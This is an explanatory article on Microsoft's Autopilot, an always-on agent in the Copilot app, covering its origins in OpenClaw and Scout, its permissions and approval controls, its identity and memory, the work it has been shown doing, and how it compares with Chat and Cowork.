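# Autopilot, the always-on agent in Microsoft's Copilot app

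## What Autopilot is and where it came from

Autopilot is an AI agent for office workers and one of the three parts of Microsoft's Copilot app. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, instead of only answering a question. The user gives Autopilot a name and a goal, and it works towards that goal on Microsoft's servers for days or weeks, whether or not the user's laptop is on. It works in the user's email, Teams chats and files, and in some web applications. Microsoft announced it on 25 September 2026. On 17 November, Spataro (2026), the company's chief marketing officer for AI at Work, announced in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* that early-access customers would start to receive it that day.

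In the demonstration that accompanies Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent*, Autopilot prepares an expense claim. It collects receipts from the user's inbox, opens the company's expense application in a browser on a cloud computer and fills in the line items. It then checks with the user before submitting the form. The presenter, Adam Sheppard, is a product manager for Autopilot, so this is Microsoft showing its own product at its best.

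Autopilot is unrelated to Windows Autopilot, an older Microsoft service that IT departments use to set up new PCs. Microsoft also uses "autopilot" as a common noun for agents that companies build themselves on its cloud. Each of these agents has a mailbox, a Teams account and a manager in the organisation chart. *Autopilots* (Baeke, 2026) describes building one called DocHelper, which summarises documents that colleagues send it and extracts key fields. Autopilot in the Copilot app comes ready-made, and each one works for a particular person.

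### The app around it

Copilot is Microsoft's brand for its AI assistants, and the Copilot app now has three sections: Home, Code and Autopilot. Home has two modes, Chat and Cowork. Chat answers a question or request at once. Cowork takes a multi-step task, such as a customer briefing or a response to a tender, and works on it until it is finished. Home also contains versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so Copilot can create and edit files while colleagues work on them. In Code, a user describes a small application, a tracker or a dashboard in ordinary language and Copilot builds it.

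Quickenden (2026), a consultant, distinguishes Copilot's modes by what the user hands over, which is a question for Chat, a piece of work for Cowork, and a continuing responsibility for Autopilot. The post, *Copilot Autopilot is coming…*, is based on the announcements at Microsoft's Ignite conference.

A tenant is an organisation's closed area of Microsoft's cloud, with its own users, data and rules. Autopilot runs inside the tenant of its user's employer, and much of Microsoft's case for the product depends on this.

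### OpenClaw

Autopilot grew out of Microsoft's experiments with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs continuously. Peter Steinberger, who has since joined OpenAI, created OpenClaw, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Scout, New Enterprise Autopilot Built on OpenClaw, Announced at Build 2026* (2026). OpenClaw can read and write files on the user's computer, run scripts, control a browser and start other agents that work in parallel. It remembers context from one job to the next and does not need a new prompt for every step.

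That last property attracted Microsoft. Even a capable chatbot does nothing between prompts, so the user has to remember what needs doing and ask for it. In the post that launched its first agent of this type, Microsoft argued that most systems "still stop at answering the question" and that the real gain lies in following through. Shackley, a Microsoft employee, similarly recalls in *sixty days with microsoft scout* that with earlier assistants nothing happened unless the user was there to make it happen.

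Shackley had nevertheless stayed away from the autonomous agents that appeared in 2025, because giving one access to personal files and accounts seemed too risky. InfoQ mentions an OpenClaw agent that got stuck in a loop and sent 500 messages, and quotes an analysis that concluded nobody should run the software, at home or in a company, until its developers had rebuilt it around security. The risk is greater for an employer than for a hobbyist, because the agent can reach other people's data as well as the user's own. Jacob Andreou, a Microsoft executive, conceded that the autonomy and flexibility that make a long-running agent good also make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin" (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new OS for work’*).

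Microsoft responded by keeping the agent always on but putting it under the controls that companies already use for their staff. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the result "enterprise-grade Claws" (TechRadar, *'A new category of agents'*). An early user who writes as A Guide to Cloud installed the first version under the name Clawpilot, which made the link to OpenClaw even clearer. Microsoft also contributed code to OpenClaw that lets organisations running the open-source version check whether their set-up meets their own security and compliance rules.

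Companies that want a governed agent of this type may soon have an open-source alternative to Microsoft's. OpenClaw Enterprise is adding audit trails, security boundaries and separation between customers. Quickenden notes that in November 2026 its developers still offered it only for internal pilots.

### Scout, June 2026

On 2 June 2026, at its Build developer conference, Microsoft introduced a category of agents called Autopilots, the first of which was Microsoft Scout. The company defined them as always-on agents that work autonomously on a user's behalf, with their own identity.

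The launch post described Scout as an assistant for coordinating office work. It would find meeting times across time zones, flag important meetings and prepare material for them, block out calendar time for upcoming deliverables, and point out stalled decisions. Scout used Work IQ, Microsoft's system for finding relevant emails, files and messages.

Early-access customers could install Scout, a more technical product. Microsoft documented it as a desktop application for Windows and macOS that could edit files, operate a browser and run shell commands, which are typed instructions for controlling a computer. It could also manage the user's email, calendar and Teams messages. Microsoft's FAQ recommended it for software development, automation and other tasks that need access to the user's computer.

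Scout worked unattended in two ways, which Microsoft explains in the same list:

- In "heartbeat" mode it ran one prompt over and over, at an interval between 15 minutes and two hours, during working hours that the user set. The prompt might be to sort the inbox or look for clashes in the calendar.
- An "automation" was a separate task with its own trigger, either a time, such as every Monday at nine, or a condition that the user had defined.

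Both modes had tighter permissions than an ordinary conversation with Scout. Shell commands had three permission levels. Scout could run harmless commands, such as listing the files in a folder, without asking. It needed approval to install software or send anything over the network. It could not run destructive commands, such as formatting a disk, at all. Before sending an email or posting in Teams, it paused and showed what it was about to do, and the user could approve the action once, approve that kind of action permanently, or refuse.

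All this ran on the worker's own computer, which gave Scout the same reach as OpenClaw. But Scout also stopped when the computer did, an obvious weakness for an always-on agent.

Getting access took some effort. Scout was off by default, and a user who installed it could not sign in until the employer had met these conditions:

- The organisation had to belong to the Frontier program, through which Microsoft lets customers try Copilot features before general release.
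- An administrator had to set a policy in Intune, Microsoft's system for managing company computers.
- An administrator also had to sign an attestation accepting the terms of the preview.
- Each user needed a licence for GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, and had to sign in with a GitHub account as well as a work account.

Microsoft explained the reason for the attestation in a notice to administrators, which the IT company itelio republished in *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Some customer data left Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software suite, and went to GitHub's systems, where the AI models processed it. The GitHub licence paid for that processing. Microsoft openly stated this exception, which was considerable for a product whose selling point was that it stayed within a company's existing protections.

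The same notice also seems to conflict with the launch post about identity. According to the post, every Scout agent has its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory of accounts, so that a company can always trace an action to the agent that took it, but according to the notice, the desktop app "uses the user's identity to operate". The most likely explanation is that there were two versions of Scout. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ described the Frontier version as essentially OpenClaw on a desktop, with connections to Microsoft 365, and a second version, in private preview with selected customers, as an agent in the cloud. The Reddit user is anonymous, but the account fits the launch post, which mentions both previews and describes Scout as working "across cloud, desktop, and web". If the account is right, few people could try the version with its own identity.

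### One Copilot app instead of two

While Scout was in preview, Microsoft was rebuilding the app that would include Scout's successor, Autopilot. Until August 2026, the company offered Microsoft Copilot for consumers and a separate Microsoft 365 Copilot app, which gave access to its office software. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps*, reported on 13 August that the company had begun combining them to prepare for what it then called a "super app". TechRepublic's *Microsoft Merges Copilot Apps as Features Disappear Starting Aug. 18* (2026) gives the timetable as mid-August for phones and the web, and mid-September for Windows and Mac.

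Consumers noticed the merger most. Starting on 18 August, Microsoft withdrew Podcasts, Group Chat and the research tool Deep Research from them. It also dropped Mico, the animated character it had added to Copilot's voice mode the year before. For people with a work account, little changed except the app's icon and name. A person can sign in to the merged app with a private account and a work account together, but data does not pass between them. Autopilot operates on the work side, where an employer's security and compliance rules still apply.

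### The announcement of 25 September

Nadella promised the super app at Build in June. Executives showed it to corporate customers on 23 September, and two days later Spataro announced it publicly as simply "Copilot", with three parts called Home, Code and Autopilot. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'* that OpenAI and Anthropic had launched similar all-in-one apps in the preceding weeks, and she reads Microsoft's version as an attempt to keep customers from turning to other companies' tools.

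Microsoft briefly described Autopilot as "a persistent, proactive and personal agent". In Constantin's fuller description, the user gives the agent a name, a role and a goal. The agent has its own identity, memory and workspace in the cloud, and it keeps working while the user is away. Colleagues can mention it in Teams and Outlook much as they would mention a person. Microsoft charges for it by usage.

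Autopilot was also the least finished of the three parts. According to Spataro's text, reprinted in *Microsoft debuts new Copilot app* (Gibson, 2026), Home and Code were to reach the Frontier program within weeks, while Autopilot was only "expanding to private preview" at the end of the month. Spataro promised that users would soon be able to type what they needed and let Copilot choose between Chat, Cowork and Code. He did not list Autopilot among these modes, and users have to create one deliberately.

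### From Scout to Autopilot

For users of the Scout desktop preview, Autopilot changed where the agent runs as well as its name, though press reports treated it as Scout renamed. On the day of the announcement, *New Copilot* (Quickenden, 2026) still described Scout as AI running on the local machine. Autopilot has dedicated computing power in the cloud, so it can run when the user's computer is off.

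Before the move, Scout worked mainly in a folder on the user's hard disk and used a command line. Autopilot works mainly in Outlook, Teams and OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, and it reaches other business software through plugins or a browser on its cloud computer. Scout's documentation includes a good deal of material for programmers, and every user needed a programmer's licence. Microsoft now aims Autopilot at team leads and office workers in general, and has replaced the GitHub arrangement with its own usage-based billing.

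Microsoft explained in November that administrators can still let Autopilot's sessions run on computers their company manages, as well as in the cloud. If the Reddit user was right about the private preview, the cloud version was probably not new in September. Autopilot would then descend from the version of Scout that a few selected customers had in June, and the desktop app would be an offshoot that was easier to get.

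It is unclear whether the Scout desktop app survives as a separate product. The Copilot app now uses the name Autopilot instead of Scout, but Microsoft was still updating the desktop app eight weeks before the announcement. Releasebot's *Microsoft Scout Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an update dated 30 July, with stronger approval controls and more flexible automations. That work may have become the option to run Autopilot on managed computers, though this is a guess based on the timing and the similarity of the two.

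## How Autopilot runs

Users create an Autopilot by clicking "Create your Autopilot" in the Copilot app. Microsoft's introduction, published on 20 November 2026, lists the next steps. The user picks the agent's look, names it and chooses from suggested goals. Autopilot then maps the user's commitments, collaborators and work patterns and proposes a plan. It starts work once the user approves.

Sheppard's video covers this setup in about a minute and a half. Microsoft names the parts of the system in the written introduction but explains few of the mechanisms. The documentation for Scout is the best guide to some of them, because Microsoft had to solve many of the same problems for Scout in June. Microsoft may have solved them differently for Autopilot, since it has moved the agent from the desktop to the cloud.

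Mapping is the unusual step because a chat assistant typically starts from what the user types, whereas Autopilot starts from records of the user's existing work. This spares the user a long briefing, but the records can be incomplete or out of date. A promise made over the phone leaves no email, and someone who changed jobs last month has a mailbox full of commitments from the old job. The plan gives the user a chance to catch such errors before the agent acts on them. Microsoft does not explain whether the user can edit the plan or only accept it, or whether Autopilot asks for approval again if it later revises the plan.

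Microsoft's November steps do not include the role that Constantin mentioned in September, and the suggested goals may have taken its place.

### Goals and routines

Users direct Autopilot by giving it goals and routines in plain language. Microsoft's examples include keeping a procurement process on track, staying ahead of commitments, and sending a daily status email about a product launch. Microsoft does not define the two terms, but the examples suggest that a goal is a result the user wants, such as keeping procurement on track, and that Autopilot has to work out the steps. A routine seems to be a specific task that Autopilot repeats on a schedule, such as sending the status email.

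A routine is easier to check than a goal. A routine that sends a status email works if the email goes out every morning with the right figures. A procurement process can stall because a supplier is late, a form is missing or an approver is on holiday, and the user who sets the goal will not have listed all these possibilities. Autopilot has to detect the problem and assess whether it matters. If it misses a problem, the user sees nothing, just as on a day when nothing needed doing.

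Scout similarly separated its periodic heartbeat from its automations. According to A Guide to Cloud, each automation had a name, a trigger, a stored prompt and a history of past runs, and an Autopilot routine presumably needs much the same. A goal is more like the heartbeat, because the agent has to keep checking what has changed. But the heartbeat only repeated a prompt, while Autopilot also has a plan it can measure progress against.

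Some goals, such as staying ahead of one's commitments, have no natural end. Microsoft does not explain how Autopilot recognises that it has reached a goal, or whether it drops one that has become pointless. Since customers pay by usage, a forgotten goal could keep costing them money.

### The working cycle

Suppose a user asks Autopilot to keep a procurement process on track. Going by Microsoft's description, the agent may start work when a supplier's message arrives, when a routine is due, or when somebody mentions the agent in Teams.

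Microsoft says Autopilot "watches for updates" but doesn't explain how. The email system could alert the agent when a message arrives, or the agent could check for messages at intervals. Scout did both: it ran scheduled checks, called heartbeats, and an email from a particular person could start an automation between them. Shackley, who almost always keeps Teams on Do Not Disturb, had a heartbeat scan Teams and email every 30 minutes, so an urgent question from a supplier could wait up to half an hour. More frequent checks would shorten the wait, but if the agent is billed by usage, even checks that find nothing may cost money.

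After waking, Autopilot uses Work IQ to help gather the new message, its thread, the related files and the current plan.

Autopilot then either acts on its own or asks the user. Microsoft promises that it will involve the user "only for the decisions that need you". In Microsoft's examples, it flags a delivery that needs approval or a supplier's purchase order with a deadline, and lists the actions the user can take. Administrators can let agent actions go through without approval, but in many cases the AI model presumably has to distinguish a routine follow-up from a decision that needs the user. In the introduction, Microsoft gives no criteria for this and doesn't explain what Autopilot does if a deadline passes before the user answers.

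An agent that seldom asks its user for approval may commit the company to a purchase without it, but frequent requests interrupt the user and add messages to answer. Microsoft showed one way to reduce the interruptions on stage at Ignite. Quickenden reports that an Autopilot called Sebastian drafted 40 replies to Teams messages, ranked them by priority and queued them for the user to edit. The user can review them all in one sitting, but may stop reading closely before the end.

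A language model by itself retains nothing from one run to the next. After each step, the software around the model has to save the goal, the plan, the finished steps and any unanswered questions, then supply them again when work resumes. If a supplier replies nine days later, Autopilot needs that record intact to match the reply to the right purchase order.

Microsoft does not describe a record of Autopilot's runs. In Scout, an automation's history showed when each run took place, how it ended and what it flagged for the user, and an Activity screen listed past and upcoming runs. Autopilot's users will need something similar to tell where a project stands after a week away.

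### Identity

Autopilot has its identity in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for governing agents. Quickenden writes that the user can decide whether colleagues also interact with the agent. When someone mentions Autopilot in a Teams thread, it can draft a document for the group's decision or book a meeting.

In its introduction, Microsoft doesn't say whether Autopilot has its own mailbox and address or works from its user's mailbox. Baeke explains how Microsoft handles this for agents that companies build themselves. When someone takes on such an agent, Entra creates an agent identity and a user account for it. Each kind of agent has a blueprint, which Baeke compares to a job description. The blueprint holds the credentials and obtains each agent's access tokens, which let software into a system. The agents have no passwords or keys of their own, so an attacker who got into one would find none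 to steal.

The blueprint also lists the permissions this kind of agent needs, such as reading the mail people send it. These take effect only after an administrator consents. Every agent created from the blueprint then inherits the same basic permissions.

Microsoft could run thousands of Autopilots this way without an administrator having to set up each one, and the shared name makes it plausible that it does. But Autopilot needs access to its user's existing mail and files, whereas people send DocHelper, Baeke's agent, the documents it should read. A separate identity does not provide that access, so the user or the employer has to grant it. Microsoft does not explain how the agent's permissions and the user's combine. Depending on how they do, Autopilot could answer a question in a group thread with material that the rest of the group is not allowed to see.

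### Work IQ

Autopilot cannot reread a user's whole mailbox every time it wakes, so it depends on what Work IQ selects. At its Ignite conference, Microsoft (2025) described Work IQ as a layer that combines a company's data with memory and inference. Besides messages and files, it draws on the user's preferences, habits, work patterns and relationships. Copilot can use these to predict the "next best action". Autopilot maps similar information during setup, so Work IQ probably supplies much of that map.

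According to Spataro, Microsoft 365 holds more than 19.5 exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and customers add 90 billion emails, 15 billion Teams messages and 10 billion files every week. One person's Autopilot handles a tiny fraction of this, but even a single mailbox can hold several versions of the same purchase order. Spataro argues that the hard part is identifying what matters for the task and what the model can ignore, and that access to the data is not enough.

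Work IQ can also fail here. If it returns the original order but not the later email cancelling it, the model has no sign that anything is missing and may chase the supplier for goods nobody wants. Spataro, who is promoting the product, claims that Work IQ gives accurate, efficient answers that conventional interfaces between programs cannot match, but he offers no measurements.

### Memory

Quickenden writes that Autopilot can take in its user's priorities and preferences and carry context across conversations, projects and routines. Scout had a similar memory. Microsoft documented that it retained preferences and decisions and could search its past sessions for earlier work.

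It is less clear where Autopilot's memory is stored. Microsoft says in its developer guidance that Work IQ gives agents a persistent memory of how teams work, but Constantin reports that Autopilot has its own memory. Autopilot may use both, with Work IQ for the organisation's habits and a private store for the agent's own projects.

Autopilot saves preferences and decisions from one task in memory and uses them as background for later tasks, when they may be out of date. If it remembers that a manager approves purchases, and that manager moves to another team, it may keep sending requests to the wrong person until somebody notices. If a chat assistant used the same outdated fact, the user would at least read its answer before acting on it. Microsoft does not explain in the introduction whether users can inspect and correct what Autopilot remembers, or what happens to the memory when an employee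 leaves.

### Plugins and skills

Plugins connect Autopilot to other systems. Microsoft says these include Work IQ, other agents, and business services from Microsoft and other companies. Skills let Autopilot produce particular kinds of work, such as Word documents, Excel workbooks, and designs in Figma, a program for designing websites and apps. To report on a procurement process, Autopilot might use a plugin to fetch the orders from a purchasing system and a skill to put them into a workbook.

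Scout's equivalent of plugins used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside systems. Shackley connected Scout to Microsoft's technical documentation, GitHub and Azure DevOps, a system for managing software projects. This let Scout look up instructions, read and change code, and check on work items in one conversation. Shackley credits these connections with turning Scout from an assistant into "something closer to a coworker". Each connection also adds a place where a mistake can do damage and a service whose failure can delay the work. Microsoft does not say in the introduction whether Autopilot's plugins use the same protocol.

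Autopilot can pass part of a job to another agent through a plugin. Scout could also start its own helper agents, which Microsoft recommended for broad questions. Several of them could search different sources in parallel, check claims and compile the findings. Microsoft has not described Autopilot splitting up work internally in this way.

In Scout, the agent loaded skills during a conversation as it needed them, and the language model chose which one fitted the request. A Guide to Cloud found seven skills in the installed program, although Microsoft's overview listed only five. The two missing from the overview drew diagrams and prepared expense reports. Microsoft now uses an expense demonstration to promote Autopilot, but Scout already had a skill for this work.

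The same blogger sent Scout a one-line request for a sample dashboard of monthly cloud costs, using invented data. Scout produced an interactive page with charts and controls, in a single file that opens in any browser. The example shows how little instruction a skill needs. But looking finished doesn't mean a dashboard's figures are correct, since one built on the wrong purchase orders would look just as good.

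### Cloud compute and the Remote Computer

Microsoft gives each Autopilot "dedicated" computing power, which could mean a machine that never stops or capacity that the company starts up whenever there is work. The introduction doesn't include the size or location of this computing power, or what happens to a half-finished task if the machine fails.

Autopilot operates a browser on a cloud computer called the Remote Computer. Microsoft does not explain whether this is part of the same machine. Autopilot can use the browser for web applications that have no plugin. Agents that operate a browser generally work in a loop, in which the model receives a picture or description of the page, chooses something to click or type, and then checks the page again. In the expense demonstration, Autopilot uses this loop to turn the receipts into a form ready to submit.

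This method gives Autopilot access to many more applications, but it is more fragile than a plugin. A plugin exchanges data in an agreed format, whereas a web page can change its layout, show an unexpected pop-up or log the agent out halfway through a form. The choice of model may affect how well an agent handles these problems. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, customers can choose the model for agents that navigate changing screens. The options include Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent. Microsoft has not named the model that operates Autopilot's Remote Computer.

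Microsoft also does not explain whether Autopilot signs in to other applications as its user or under its own identity. A company's expense application, for example, has to identify the employee making the claim. If Autopilot signs in as the user, the application may record its actions as the user's own, while a separate identity is one the application would have to recognise. In the demonstration, Autopilot checks with the user before it submits the claim, which gives the user a last chance to spot an amount on the wrong line.

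### Sessions on managed devices

Microsoft lists sessions on managed devices (computers an employer controls) among the administrator's settings, but does not explain what Autopilot can do in those sessions that it cannot do in the cloud.

Mitchell (2026) reported in *Microsoft launches Scout personal agent for 365 work* that Scout's users could talk to it through Teams but needed the desktop app for browser activity and local resources. If managed-device sessions work the same way, Autopilot could use files that haven't been uploaded to OneDrive and programs installed only on the employee's computer.

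When Autopilot works on the user's computer, the computer has to stay on and awake, as with Scout. Microsoft promises that Autopilot keeps working after the user powers off the laptop, but this can only apply to work in the cloud. A project that lasts for weeks might need both, for example to monitor a supplier's emails in the cloud and then update a spreadsheet on a laptop. Microsoft does not explain whether Autopilot can move a task between the two, or whether it waits for the laptop to come back on.

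### Which AI models it uses

Microsoft does not name the models behind Autopilot in the introduction, but they are probably among those that Copilot already uses. Spataro writes that Copilot combines leading models from across the industry, and that employees can choose OpenAI or Anthropic models themselves, within limits set by their organisation. They can also leave the choice to a function called Auto, which selects a model and a level of effort for each task, balancing quality against speed and cost.

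Spataro describes Auto as a feature of Copilot in general, and specifically as what powers the box in Home where users type their requests. He does not mention Autopilot there. The only direct evidence about Autopilot's models is that Microsoft includes "top AI models" among the Autopilot usage figures in its reports for administrators. The plural implies that Autopilot runs on more than one model. Auto could explain that, but so could users choosing the model themselves or Microsoft assigning different models to different jobs.

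Automatic model selection would suit Autopilot because its tasks vary in difficulty. A cheap model could check an inbox in which nothing has changed, while weighing up a late delivery might justify a more capable one. But the cheap model would also decide whether anything in the inbox needed a closer look. If it missed the supplier's warning about the delay, the more capable model would never receive it.

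## What work Autopilot does

Most of the work Microsoft has shown Autopilot doing is coordination. The agent tracks promises, chases replies, sends progress reports, fills in forms and books meetings. Microsoft has demonstrated it on an expense claim, a product launch and a backlog of Teams messages. The company has published only short descriptions of other kinds of work.

### Keeping track and following up

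Autopilot monitors its user's channels, the shared discussion spaces in Teams, and tracks commitments. Microsoft does not define a commitment, but in an office it is usually a promise such as "I'll send you the figures by Thursday". To track one, the agent has to recognise the promise, work out who owes what to whom, and later check whether the person has kept it. The last step is probably the hardest, because somebody may put the figures in a shared folder without sending a message. An agent that checks only the email thread would then remind them about work they have already done.

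In Quickenden's own hypothetical example, a user asks Autopilot to keep them on top of whatever needs their attention that week. The agent could then monitor activity, prepare material the user is likely to need and raise decisions as they come up.

Autopilot can also write to colleagues to ask for updates without waiting for a new instruction, according to TecStudio's *Microsoft Copilot Autopilot executa tarefas mesmo com o notebook desligado* (2026), a Brazilian news report that draws on the site Windows Latest. This saves the user a chore but interrupts the colleague. In a team where everyone has an Autopilot, several agents might ask the same person about the same document.

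At Ignite, Microsoft used an Autopilot called Sebastian to demonstrate how the agent answers messages. According to Quickenden, Sebastian helped its user prepare for the day, work through conversations that needed a reply and coordinate meetings. The user still had to go through a ranked queue of 40 drafts, correct them and decide what to send.

At half a minute each, 40 drafts take 20 minutes to review, which is quicker than writing 40 replies if most of the drafts need little editing. Quickenden does not report how many were ready to send, so it is unclear how much time Sebastian saved. An agent can easily draft a reply confirming a meeting on Tuesday, because everything it needs is in the thread, but a reply that agrees to a price may depend on something only the user knows.

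The user also relies on Sebastian to choose which conversations to answer. If it wrongly decides that a message needs no answer, that message never enters the queue, so the user won't discover the mistake even by carefully reviewing all 40 drafts.

### Reports and forms

One of Microsoft's examples of recurring work is a daily status email about a product launch. To write it, Autopilot would have to collect the latest news from messages and files and work out what had changed since the day before. The email can only be as current as those records. If the team agrees in person to delay the launch by a week and nobody writes it down, Autopilot will keep sending the old date. The user can catch this by reading each email before it goes out, but then they have to spend time on the report every day.

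The expense claim is the easiest of the demonstrations to judge, because it ends in a form that the user can check line by line. In Microsoft's demonstration, the agent completes the form from receipts in the inbox, and the user only has to approve it. But approving it properly takes some care. A paper taxi receipt won't be in the inbox, so Autopilot cannot claim for it unless the user adds it. A hotel may send both a booking confirmation and a final invoice, and an agent that treats them as two purchases will claim for the same room twice. Some receipts in a work inbox may also be for private purchases.

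This part of Microsoft's video lasts 64 seconds. Microsoft has probably shortened the recording, because agents that work through a browser usually pause between clicks. Speed matters less for Autopilot than for a chat assistant, since the user can do something else while it works, but the claim still has to wait until the user is free to check it.

### Group work and long projects

In the product launch demonstration, someone in a Teams thread mentions Autopilot, and the agent drafts a decision document and books a call. A decision document sets out what a group has to decide, usually with the options and the arguments for each. The people in the thread still have to read the document, hold the call and make the decision.

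Microsoft's caption for this demonstration also lists "the whole team aligned" as a result. The two things Autopilot produces give the team an occasion to agree, but they can't guarantee that it will. If Autopilot leaves one person's objection out of the draft, colleagues who read only that document may think the matter is settled.

Microsoft says Autopilot checks with the user before submitting the expense claim, but mentions no check before it books the group call. TecStudio reports that a setup notice warns users that the agent may act without asking for confirmation at every step. A badly timed call does less harm than a false expense claim because the group can move it. But the whole group sees the mistake, whereas the user can correct an expense claim in private.

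The launch demonstration covers one moment in a longer project, but Microsoft also promises that Autopilot can drive projects lasting weeks, across Outlook, Teams, OneDrive and web applications. One of its examples is a supplier review, in which a company assesses how well a supplier is serving it. According to TecStudio, the agent draws up the schedule and work plan, prepares meetings, follows up afterwards and asks the people involved for information. TecStudio points out that the project coordinator normally does this work, and that somebody still has to set the direction. Presumably a person also decides whether to keep the supplier.

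A long project combines the other kinds of work, so a mistake in one can spread to the rest. If Autopilot puts the wrong deadline in the work plan, its reminders and meeting invitations will use it too. The user can catch an error in the expense claim before it has any effect, but colleagues on a supplier review may work to the wrong date for a week before anyone notices.

Autopilot may also be able to do more specialised work with the plugins and skills for sales, service, finance and legal teams that Spataro announced on 17 November. He presented them as additions to Copilot as a whole, so Autopilot may not be able to use all of them.

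### How reliably it does the work

In its introduction, Microsoft gives no success rate for these tasks and quotes no customer who has used Autopilot for them. The demonstrations are evidence that the agent can do the work at least once, on examples Microsoft chose, but they are weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

Suppose an agent enters each line of an expense claim correctly 99% of the time, and that errors in different lines are independent. It would complete a 20-line claim without error about 82% of the time (0.99^20), so nearly one claim in five would contain a mistake. A single demonstration of the same task would still succeed about four times in five, and a company making a video could record it again after a failure.

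Few people outside Microsoft have had time to find out how Autopilot performs. Millward (2026) reported in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* that the private preview was due to begin at the end of September. The rollout to Frontier customers began on 17 November. The next day, Office Watch (2026), an independent site about Microsoft's office software, listed Autopilot in *Microsoft Ignite 2026* among the features that need early access, an extra licence or both. By early December, Frontier customers had had Autopilot for less than three weeks. Some could have tested it on dozens of expense claims, but hardly any could have used it to complete a project lasting several weeks.

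Quickenden and TecStudio describe what Microsoft announced, and neither reports using Autopilot. The closest thing to users' accounts comes from people who tried Scout, its predecessor. Shackley and A Guide to Cloud both wrote favourably about Scout, but Shackley works for Microsoft, and the sample dashboard in A Guide to Cloud used invented data, so no one was relying on its figures. Both used the desktop app, and their experience is little evidence of how well Autopilot fills in forms on a cloud computer or manages a project over several weeks.

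Microsoft says the reports it provides to administrators cover adoption, spending, session trends, the tools Autopilot uses most and the most active groups. These figures measure activity, so an Autopilot that sends 50 unnecessary reminders would look busier than one that sends five useful ones. To judge the quality of the work, a company would have to track results itself, such as how many expense claims its finance department accepts without correction or how many drafted replies employees send unchanged.

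## How Autopilot differs from Chat and Cowork

Copilot's other two modes can already do much of the work that Microsoft demonstrates with Autopilot. Chat can draft a reply to a colleague, and Cowork can send it, book the meeting it proposes and prepare the slides. Autopilot differs mostly in what happens after these tasks are done.

### How Chat and Cowork work

A Chat user types a question or request, attaches a file if necessary, and gets an answer within seconds or minutes. Chat then waits for the next message. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* recommends Chat for quick summaries, drafts and answers, which the user then acts on. But in its October update, Microsoft (2026) listed taking actions among Chat's abilities and announced that skills, until then a Cowork feature, would reach Chat in November.

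A Cowork user describes the result they want, ideally in detail. The example request in Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works* specifies the recipients (the marketing team), the content (last week's campaign results) and the format (a PDF). Cowork breaks the request into steps, finds relevant material with Work IQ and loads the skills it needs. A side panel shows a log of the steps and the percentage completed. If something is unclear, Cowork may ask a question and suggest a few answers, but the user can skip the question. The user can also send new instructions while Cowork is working.

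Cowork can divide a large job among subagents, much as Scout did with its helper agents. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) gives an example in which subagents research each of a company's competitors in parallel and Cowork combines the findings into one brief. In November, only Frontier customers had this feature.

Before sending an email, posting in Teams or sharing a document, Cowork normally pauses and shows the user what it is about to do. The user can approve the action once, allow similar actions for the rest of the conversation, or cancel. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) says that the user approves "each action before it happens", which is probably too broad, since a user who has allowed similar actions no longer approves each of them.

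A Cowork task typically takes minutes to hours. It ends when Cowork has produced the result or the user cancels, and any finished files go into the user's OneDrive. If the user loses the connection, Cowork keeps the progress it makes while they are disconnected.

### Moving a request from Chat to Cowork

Chat and Cowork share one text box in Home. When a request in Chat needs more than an answer, Copilot may show a card that recommends Cowork. If the user accepts, Copilot transfers the request and the relevant parts of the conversation, so the user doesn't have to explain the job again. According to Microsoft's *Home* (2026), this feature became generally available in November.

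Spataro also writes that the transfer happens only if the user agrees. But Microsoft's product page for Cowork says that Copilot "dynamically picks the right mode", which suggests that the user has less say. The user's agreement matters because, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft's Copilot Super App* (2026), the fixed licence fee covers Chat, while Cowork is billed by usage. A user who accepts the card therefore starts spending the employer's money, perhaps without realising it.

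Users can also open Autopilot from Home, talk to it there and follow its activity. But Microsoft has not described a card that offers to pass a Cowork task to Autopilot. If a task keeps needing follow-up, the user has to notice and give Autopilot a goal.

### The three modes compared

The table combines Microsoft's descriptions with Office Watch's account of the charges. The Autopilot column relies the most on Microsoft's word.

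| | Chat | Cowork | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the work | The user | The user, or a schedule or event the user has chosen | The agent, in pursuit of the user's goal; the user or a colleague can also ask |
| How long it lasts | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours per task | Days or weeks |
| Whose identity it acts under | The user's | The user's | Its own |
| What it remembers | The conversation, and whatever the user keeps in a project | The task, and whatever the user keeps in a project | Priorities and context across conversations, projects and routines |
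| Where it runs | Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft's cloud, with some browser work on the user's computer | Its own cloud computer, and managed computers if the employer allows it |
| Whether colleagues can address it | No | No | Yes, if the user or employer enables this |
| How Microsoft charges for it | Licence fee, with extra charges for the newest models | By usage, on top of the licence | By usage, on top of the licence |

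A project in the memory row is a folder in the Copilot app that holds related chats, tasks, files and standing instructions. Chat and Cowork both use projects, so a user can return after a week without explaining the background again.

### One supplier contract in all three modes

In a hypothetical example, a company's contract with a packaging supplier ends in three weeks, and a purchasing manager has to get a decision on whether to renew it.

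In Chat, the manager attaches the contract and asks for a summary. Chat lists the price, the delivery terms and the limits on the supplier's liability. The manager checks these against the contract and decides what to do next.

**Cowork.** The manager asks Cowork for a comparison with two rival quotes and a draft letter requesting a better price. Cowork finds the quotes in the manager's email, builds a workbook and writes the letter, then pauses before sending it. The manager adds a delivery charge that Cowork missed in one of the quotes and approves the letter. Cowork finishes its task on the first day, but the contract still has nearly three weeks left and the supplier has not replied.

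**Autopilot.** The manager sets the goal of reaching a decision before the contract ends. Autopilot asks the legal department about the liability clause and the finance department about the budget. Finance doesn't reply, so Autopilot sends a reminder on day 5. When the supplier offers a lower price on day 9, Autopilot updates the comparison. On day 16 it presents the remaining options to the manager, who chooses one. Autopilot then tells the supplier and books a call to settle the details.

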